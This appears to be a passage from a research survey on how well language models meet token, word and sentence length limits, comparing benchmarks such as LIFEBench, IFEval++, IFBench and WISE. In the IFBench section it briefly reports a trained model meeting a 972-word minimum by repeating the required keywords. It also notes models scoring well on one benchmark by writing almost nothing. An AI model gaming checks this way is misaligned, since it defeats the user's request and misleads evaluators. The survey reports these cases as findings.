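| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71% | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |

The researchers caution that these scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because the unit is different. The range of targets probably differs too. The paper's main text gives targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens, while an appendix lists the original ten, from 16 to 8,192. The scores fit the shorter range, since GPT-4o wrote only about 1,000 words when given a LIFEBench target of 8,192 and could hardly have scored 98.5 on minimums that went up to 8,192 tokens.

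The commercial models met almost every minimum and broke many maximums, so they mostly wrote too much. They may have treated "tokens" as "words". A model that did this and wrote exactly the stated number of words would produce English text about a third too long, and would score about 50 on exact limits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than that without reasoning, and their average misses were much larger than a third, so confusing the units can't be the whole explanation.

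Reasoning raised the exact scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 to 18 points and their at-most scores by 6 to 16 points. In the original LIFEBench comparison, by contrast, every reasoning model had a lower at-most score than its non-reasoning counterpart.

### Steering by the predicted remaining length

The Length Value Model is a second, smaller model that reads the request and the unfinished answer and estimates how many tokens are still to come. Its training needs no human labels. The researchers collect finished answers, in which the number of tokens left at every point is known, and convert that number into a value between −1 and 0:

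value = −(1 − γⁿ)

Here n is the number of tokens left, and γ is a constant slightly below 1. With the setting for Qwen2.5 models, 0.997, the values are:

| Tokens left | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.03 | −0.26 | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.998 |

The conversion keeps very long answers from dominating training. On this scale, the difference between 10 and 100 tokens left is much larger than the difference between 1,000 and 2,000.

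At each step, the main model proposes its 15 most probable next tokens, and the smaller model estimates the remaining length after each one. If the target is 512 tokens and the answer already has 412, the software looks for a value near −0.26, which corresponds to 100 tokens left. If "However" gets −0.40 (about 170 tokens left) and "Overall" gets −0.25 (about 96), the software picks "Overall".

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exact score rose from 30.9 to 64.8, and its average miss fell from 71% to 44%. The 44% figure is uncertain because a separate test with the same number of candidates gave 26.5%. Gu and colleagues' method, which repeatedly revises an answer using an outside count, scored 71.3 with eight rounds. Combining the two methods raised the score to 83.6 and cut the average miss from 14% to 6%.

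When the limit is a maximum, the software always picks the token that points to the earliest end, whether the limit is 50 tokens or 1,000, so it doesn't adjust the answer to the limit. The method also slows generation, which took 4.55 times as long when the smaller model ran at every step and 1.9 times as long when it ran only where the main model was unsure of the next token.

Xie and Lee's countdown worked very well for GPT-4.1 with word limits, but here Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored slightly lower with it (28.8) than with a plain request. Counting down in tokens may be harder because the model has to number fragments of words. But the countdown had also increased some small models' errors when the unit was words, so the unit may not be the cause.

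### The same models under three units

Xiao and colleagues gave the same models limits in tokens, words and sentences. Their targets ran from 100 to 400 for tokens and words, and from 5 to 30 for sentences. Dividing each average miss by the average target, which is 250 tokens or words or 17.5 sentences, puts the results for plain requests on roughly the same scale:

| Task | Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
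|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report summaries | Qwen3-4B | 23% | 28% | 91% |
| Report summaries | Qwen3-8B | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Report summaries | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43% | 13% | 17% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 32% | 11% | 63% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-8B | 32% | 22% | 15% |
| Biographies | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39% | 21% | 28% |
| General questions | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 18% | 10% |
| General questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 16% | 20% |

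Llama did better with words than with tokens on all three tasks. It missed token limits by about as much as it would have if it had written the requested number of words instead, although the averages don't show whether its answers were too long or too short. The Qwen3 models did slightly better with tokens on report summaries and better with words on the other two tasks. A model's results with one unit are therefore a poor guide to its results with another.

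### Counting sentences

To count sentences, a program has to find where each one ends. The simplest rule is to look for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and a capital letter. Abbreviations break this rule. "Dr. Shah arrived at 5 p.m. She examined the patient" has two sentences, but the program counts three because it also finds an end after "Dr." If it ignores full stops after a list of abbreviations that includes "Dr." and "p.m.", it counts only one. More sophisticated tools, such as the one in NLTK that Xiao and colleagues used, also use the surrounding words, but they still make mistakes.

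Lists and headings cause a different problem, because the right count is unclear. If an answer has a numbered list with "Passport", "Tickets" and "Cash" on separate lines, a reader might count three sentences or none. The simple rule treats the full stop after each number as the end of a sentence, so it divides the list into four pieces. If the list has bullet points instead, there are no full stops, and the rule joins the whole list to the next sentence. A heading without a full stop also becomes part of the sentence below it. A model could therefore fail a sentence limit because of its formatting.

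Exact sentence counts are hard for models to meet, even in plain prose. Xiao and colleagues found that models wrote exactly the requested number of sentences 16% to 49% of the time across the eight combinations of task and model in the table. By comparison, the models that Dussolle and colleagues tested followed about three-quarters of IFEval's sentence limits, which include minimums and maximums.

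Qwen3-4B's average miss of 91% on report summaries may come mostly from a few very long outputs. Adding a worked example to the prompt cut the average miss from 15.9 sentences to 8.2, but raised the share of exact answers only from 16.4% to 18.4%.

Training made models better at meeting token and word targets but worse at meeting sentence targets. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers to general questions, after changing the length targets in the requests to match, or nearly match, the lengths of those answers. The share of answers within ten tokens of the target rose from 9% to 31%, and the share within ten words rose from 15% to 25%. But the share with exactly the right number of sentences fell from 49% to 19%, even though the sentence targets in the training data were exact. Llama's share fell from 33% to 11%.

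### Asking for a limit and enforcing one

Token limits matter most for reasoning models, whose working can be many times longer than the answer. There are three common ways to limit it:

| Method | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|
| A budget stated in the request | Nothing; the model can continue |
| A forced end to the working | Software ends the working, and the model begins its answer |
| A cap on output tokens | The text stops, even if the answer hasn't begun |

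Only the first method tests whether a model follows an instruction. With the other two, the software guarantees compliance, so the remaining question is how much this reduces the quality of the output.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a program that counts the model's reasoning tokens. When the count reaches the budget, the program blocks every token except the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

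A token cap can cut a model off before it answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. With reasoning on and a cap of 256 tokens, the model's working used all 256 tokens on average, and its accuracy was 8.4%. With reasoning off and a cap of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 93.2%.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that shows Claude a countdown of its remaining token budget during a long task. The budget covers Claude's reasoning, output and tool use. It is advisory, so Claude can exceed it.

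### Training a model to respect a budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to follow instructions such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." They added a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens to each of about 40,000 mathematics questions and rewarded each response by this formula:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × distance from the target in tokens

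A correct response that misses the target by 500 tokens scores 0.85, and a wrong response that hits the target scores zero. The target applies to the whole output, including the answer, despite the word "think".

They tested the model, L1-Exact, with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, then trained it for another 500 steps:

| Questions | Mean error | RMS error | Mean error, more training | RMS error, more training |
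|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The mean error of about 3% on mathematics that Aggarwal and Welleck highlight overstates how precisely length is controlled. They average the output lengths before comparing them with the target, so long and short responses cancel out. The root-mean-square (RMS) error, which avoids this by squaring each miss before averaging, was six times as large. The extra training nearly halved the RMS error. Errors were larger on subjects outside the training data, especially with high budgets on knowledge questions, where long working is mostly unnecessary.

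A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A correct response earns more if it is well under the budget and less if it runs over, and a wrong one earns nothing. LIFT-plus models did well on AlpacaEval-LI by writing almost nothing, but L1-Max can do so only when a very short response is enough to get the answer right.

Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 with S1, a method that cuts off a model's reasoning at the token budget and inserts "Wait" if the model tries to stop early. With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher. They attribute this partly to S1 cutting off the reasoning in the middle of a step, whereas L1 learns to plan its reasoning to fit the budget.

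*BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model with special tokens that show the remaining budget. It reports the share of responses that finish within the budget and how much of the budget those responses use. The second measure identifies models that stay within the budget by stopping far too early.

### Budgets for models without special training

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning. The benchmark has 300 questions, 53 of which set a word limit, such as "When reasoning, respond with less than 80 words." In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning, and it broke the limit by restating the instruction.

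Kwon and colleagues wanted a length limit that only 20% of a model's ordinary reasoning traces would meet, so that a score of about 20% would mean the model had ignored it. But the published questions use limits based on GPT-OSS-120B, which usually had the shortest reasoning of the six models, so other models could score below 20% by ignoring the limit. Across all six kinds of instruction, which also include writing in capitals and avoiding commas, models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% in their visible answers.

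When the researchers told models that their working had broken the instruction and let them try again, compliance improved most for word limits. This may not reflect better control, since models often wrote less working on the second attempt anyway.

Verma provides the most recent measurements of stated token budgets, for two Qwen3 models on GSM8K. The prompt asked each model to keep its working under a certain number of tokens:

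| Model | Budget | Average working | Length deviation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that the budget didn't control the length of the working. The result for the tightest budget supports this, since Qwen3-8B exceeded it on 82.5% of problems. But using fewer than 1,024 tokens complies with a maximum of 1,024, and accuracy didn't fall. Qwen3-8B's working also grew by 70% when the budget quadrupled, so the budget had some effect.

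Both models showed the familiar pattern of overshooting short targets and undershooting long ones. They switched from overshooting to undershooting at different budgets, although they were given the same problems. This fits Verma's view that each model tends towards the amount of working it needs for a problem, but two models and one set of easy problems aren't enough to establish a general rule.

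Twist and colleagues found similarly weak control on harder tasks. They gave seven open models programming problems and asked them to use no more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The request clearly helped only OLMo3-7B, which exceeded the limit in 22% of responses, down from 36%. It made OpenReason-7B exceed the limit more often.

Some of the working reached the cap of 32,000 tokens before the model had written any answer. In 94% of these cases, the model was repeating itself in a loop. Forcing the working to end breaks the loop, and with the best budget this raised CodeReason-7B's share of correct answers by almost 20 percentage points. OpenReason-7B, however, did best with no working at all. Twist and colleagues chose each model's best budget after seeing the results, so a developer who had to set one in advance would probably gain less.

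## 2026: exact short counts and the wording of the instruction

The near-perfect scores on IFEval may partly reflect training on its types of instruction and its phrasing. Researchers have tested this by writing new types of instruction and rewording the old ones. The most detailed study of rewording, WISE, uses answers of only 5 to 12 words.

### New types of instruction

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of instruction that aren't in IFEval. They added the instructions to unreleased WildChat requests so that models couldn't have trained on the prompts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instructions.

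Only a few of the 58 types concern length:

- write between a minimum and a maximum number of words
- use at least a certain number of different words
- make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before
- write three sentences with the same number of characters and all different words
- tell a story in 26 sentences that start with the letters of the alphabet in order

Most of these are harder than IFEval's length limits, so a low score could come from difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The word range is the exception because IFEval has a few ranges too. A separate score for it would be a fairer test of overfitting, but the paper groups it with other counting tasks, such as mentioning a certain number of people.

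A training experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained versions of one model on IFEval's instructions, using different ranges of numbers for each version. For example, one version was trained on limits of at most 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of at most 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than versions trained on the test's own range or a wider one. Some of what a model learns from such training is therefore tied to the numbers used in it.

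Training of this kind can also teach a model to satisfy the checker without doing what the user asked. When prompted for the best price for a shop's flowers, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords, the trained model just repeated the keywords over and over.

### Small changes to familiar prompts

IFEval++, the benchmark in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change a number or the task. For example, one variant changes a request for a blog post of at least 400 words to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, the smallest relative drop of the 46 models tested. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, from 58.0% to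 22.2%.

Passing ten tests is harder than passing one, even if the wording has no effect. To measure this, the researchers also gave four models each original prompt ten times, with random variation in the output. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the prompts on a single try, 85.6% on all ten repeats, and 71.0% on all ten versions. Chance therefore explains about a third of its drop. Some of the rest may come from versions that are harder than the original, since "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400".

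The paper gives separate results for length limits. In each cell, the second figure is the share of cases in which the model passed all ten versions:

| Limit | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 96.0 → 88.0 | 95.2 → 80.0 | 85.2 → 48.0 | 83.1 → 40.0 | 89.7 → 63.3 |
| Sentences | 97.7 → 84.8 | 90.6 → 60.9 | 75.6 → 39.1 | 82.5 → 37.0 | 86.2 → 55.4 |
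| Paragraphs | 95.2 → 81.5 | 98.1 → 92.6 | 88.5 → 63.0 | 88.9 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 77.8 |

The first figure seems to be the average pass rate over all ten versions, although the paper describes it as ordinary accuracy. IFEval has 27 paragraph instructions, for instance, and no whole number of passes out of 27 gives 95.2%. If a model passed 89.7% of word limits and its failures were spread at random, it would pass all ten versions only 34% of the time. The actual average was 63.3%, so the failures were concentrated in certain cases.

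In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 48 prompts with word limits and tested each with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 as the limit. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B exceed the limit on many prompts it had passed, although the new limit is looser, so its control of length can't have been very precise at 600 words. The model was least reliable when the prompt said "around".

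### Sentence and paragraph limits in business writing

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on marketing emails, memos and similar texts. Each prompt in their benchmark, MOSAIC, contains up to 20 requirements from a pool of 21, three of which concern length.

All seven models scored above 99% on keeping sentences to 25 words, but an answer passes if at least half of its sentences are within the limit. Scores for writing two or three paragraphs ranged from 57% for Mixtral-8x7B to 99% for Qwen3 8B. Mixtral did better at keeping paragraphs to between two and four sentences, scoring 91% to Qwen3 8B's 62%.

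The low paragraph scores may come partly from a conflict between requirements. The program counts a new paragraph at every line break, and about half of the prompts also ask for the text to be organised into lists. A model that writes a ten-line list can therefore exceed the three-paragraph limit. Mixtral and the Llama models usually wrote the lists and did worse on paragraph counts than Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often left the lists out.

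### One word count, six wordings

WISE isolates the effect of wording better than any of the other benchmarks, because it varies the wording while keeping the required length the same. Zhan and colleagues wrote 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, gave each an exact target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated that target in six ways. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered every task three times with each wording.

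These are the averages for the 11 models in the main analysis, which leaves out two Gemini models:

| Wording | Exact answers | Average miss, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 |
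| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |

With the plain wording, "Answer using exactly N words", models missed the target half the time. The average error was 0.71 words, but this counts exact answers as zero, so the answers that missed were off by only about 1.4 words. With the worst wording, missed answers were off by about four words, which is a large error when the longest target is 12 words.

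Negative wording doesn't explain the differences. The awkward "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain wording, and the two instructions that begin with "Avoid" scored 18 points apart. Some models did better with a negative wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.0% with "Never use more or fewer" and 58.3% with the plain wording, and Kimi K2.6 scored 44.3% with "Avoid giving an answer" and 34.3% with the plain wording.

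### Where the number comes in the sentence

To check whether length and word order matter, Zhan and colleagues gave nine of the models two more positive wordings:

| Wording | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

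Putting the number at the end of a positive sentence lowered the average score almost as much as the worst negative wording did, but the effects varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came last but was 83.0% with the "Avoid" wording. GPT-5.5's score barely changed when the number came last (58.3% to 56.7%) but fell to 42.0% with "Avoid".

Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a mixture of length, word order and negation. A simpler explanation may be whether the wording includes the phrase "exactly N words". Wordings with the phrase averaged no more than seven points below the plain wording, while those without it averaged at least 8.6 points below. Models could have been trained on the phrase, which would support the suspicion about IFEval. But the gap between the two groups is narrow, and Claude Opus 4.8's results with "Avoid"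 don't fit the pattern. One way to test this explanation would be to keep the phrase but move it to the end of the sentence, as in "The total length of your answer should be exactly N words."

### More short answers than long ones

In a second run with the same 11 models, Zhan and colleagues added four more wordings and reported how often answers were too short or too long:

| Wording | Exact | Too short | Too long |
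|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

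Even with the plain wording, models fell short of the target more often than they exceeded it, contrary to the common claim that they write too much when the target is short. The tasks may be part of the reason, because many have a natural answer of one or two words and a model has to add words to reach even five.

Some wordings seem to make models ignore the requested count. With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of answers had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% for the plain wording. When asked for gold's chemical symbol in five words, GPT-5.5 wrote only "Au".

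### Effects on the ranking of models

Because wording affects each model differently, it can change which model looks best. These are the shares of exact answers in the second run for six of the models:

| Model | Answer using exactly N words. | Avoid using any number of words other than N. | Use no word count except N. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 78.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
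| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7% | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was well ahead with the plain wording but came fifth of the 11 models with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Excluding ties, 24.1% of model pairs swapped places between the two wordings. For the other four wordings in this run, the share was between 7.4% and 18.5%.

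Some of these reversals would have happened without the rewording. With the plain wording, five models scored between 52.7% and 57.3%, so small random differences could change their order. Zhan and colleagues gave all 11 models the plain wording in both runs, and 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) swapped places between runs. The smallest effect of rewording, 7.4%, is no bigger than the effect of repeating the test. The largest is more than twice as big, and Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 80.7% to 24.0% is far too large to be chance.

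### A range of 8 to 12 words

Models did much better when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. Zhan and colleagues tested this range on six of the 11 models, mostly smaller or older ones. With the plain wording, 89.4% of the models' answers fell within the range, whereas the same six had hit exact targets 47.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the range every time, although it had hit exact targets only 58.3% of the time.

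Wording still mattered, but less. Compliance was 85.8% with instructions not to fall outside the range and 80.6% with instructions to avoid falling outside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again the most sensitive, with compliance falling from 73.7% with the plain wording to 49.3% with "avoid". A positively worded range is a much safer request than an exact count for a caption or form field that can hold a few extra words.

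### Whether people read the wordings the same way

Ambiguous wording could explain a drop in compliance. Zhan and colleagues had five people read the six wordings from the second run, each with all four targets, and say whether the instruction required exactly that many words. All 20 judgements were "yes" for both the plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but models gave exact answers 12.2 percentage points less often with that wording than with the plain one. The other four wordings each got 18 or 19 "yes" judgements out of 20.

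So wordings that people would also misunderstand can't explain the whole effect. But the readers only interpreted the instructions, so the study has no human answers to compare with the models' answers. People might also miscount more often when the wording is awkward.

### No reasoning and little room to draft

The models mostly had to answer straight away. Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, and their 120-token cap left little room to write several drafts and check their lengths. Reasoning would probably have helped, since the reasoning model o4-mini hit exact lengths far more often than GPT-4.1 in Xie and Lee's tests.

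Counting this way takes many tokens, though. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, a limit on how many lowercase words an answer may contain raised the median length of the reasoning from 3,600 to 9,600 tokens. Instructions to include or avoid a particular word took only 2,000 to 3,000. A user who needs a ten-word label may not want to pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

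The cap may also be connected with the strange results for the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's saved answers averaged about three words whether the target was 8, 10 or 12. If hidden reasoning counted towards the 120-token cap, it could have left almost no space for the answer. Zhan and colleagues found no sign that the cap had cut answers off, but they hadn't saved the full responses, so they couldn't rule out a fault in how their software extracted the text. Leaving these models out of the main averages was reasonable, and their scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini models count.

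Counting headings and introductions as part of the answer probably made little difference. In the second run, for every wording of the instruction, fewer than 0.4% of answers opened with a phrase such as "Here is" or "The answer is".

DeepSeek Chat's results also changed between runs. With the plain wording, it gave exact answers 36.3% and 34.0% of the time in the first two runs, but 49.3% in the run that tested the position of the number. The researchers accessed the model through a general name that the company can redirect to a newer version, which may explain the jump.

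### The newest models

No published results show how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, meet exact short word counts, with or without reasoning or tools. The closest evidence is from WISE, which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but their scores differ too much to suggest a trend. With the plain wording, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 82.3% in the first run and GPT-5.5 reached 62.7%, only nine points more than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

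Other recent tests are too broad to show whether models can meet exact short counts. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis includes IFBench in *All evaluations*, its list of the benchmarks it runs, but an overall IFBench score covers 58 types of instruction, only a few of which concern length. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, all eight models had an average answer length below the limit at every maximum from 50 to 1,000 words. Each average covers 140 answers, so some may have been too long, and the test did not ask for exact counts.

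A model that can run code could count the words in a draft and correct it before replying, which would remove most of the one-word misses in WISE. Testers would need to report results with and without code execution separately, because many people use models through apps or programs that don't provide it.
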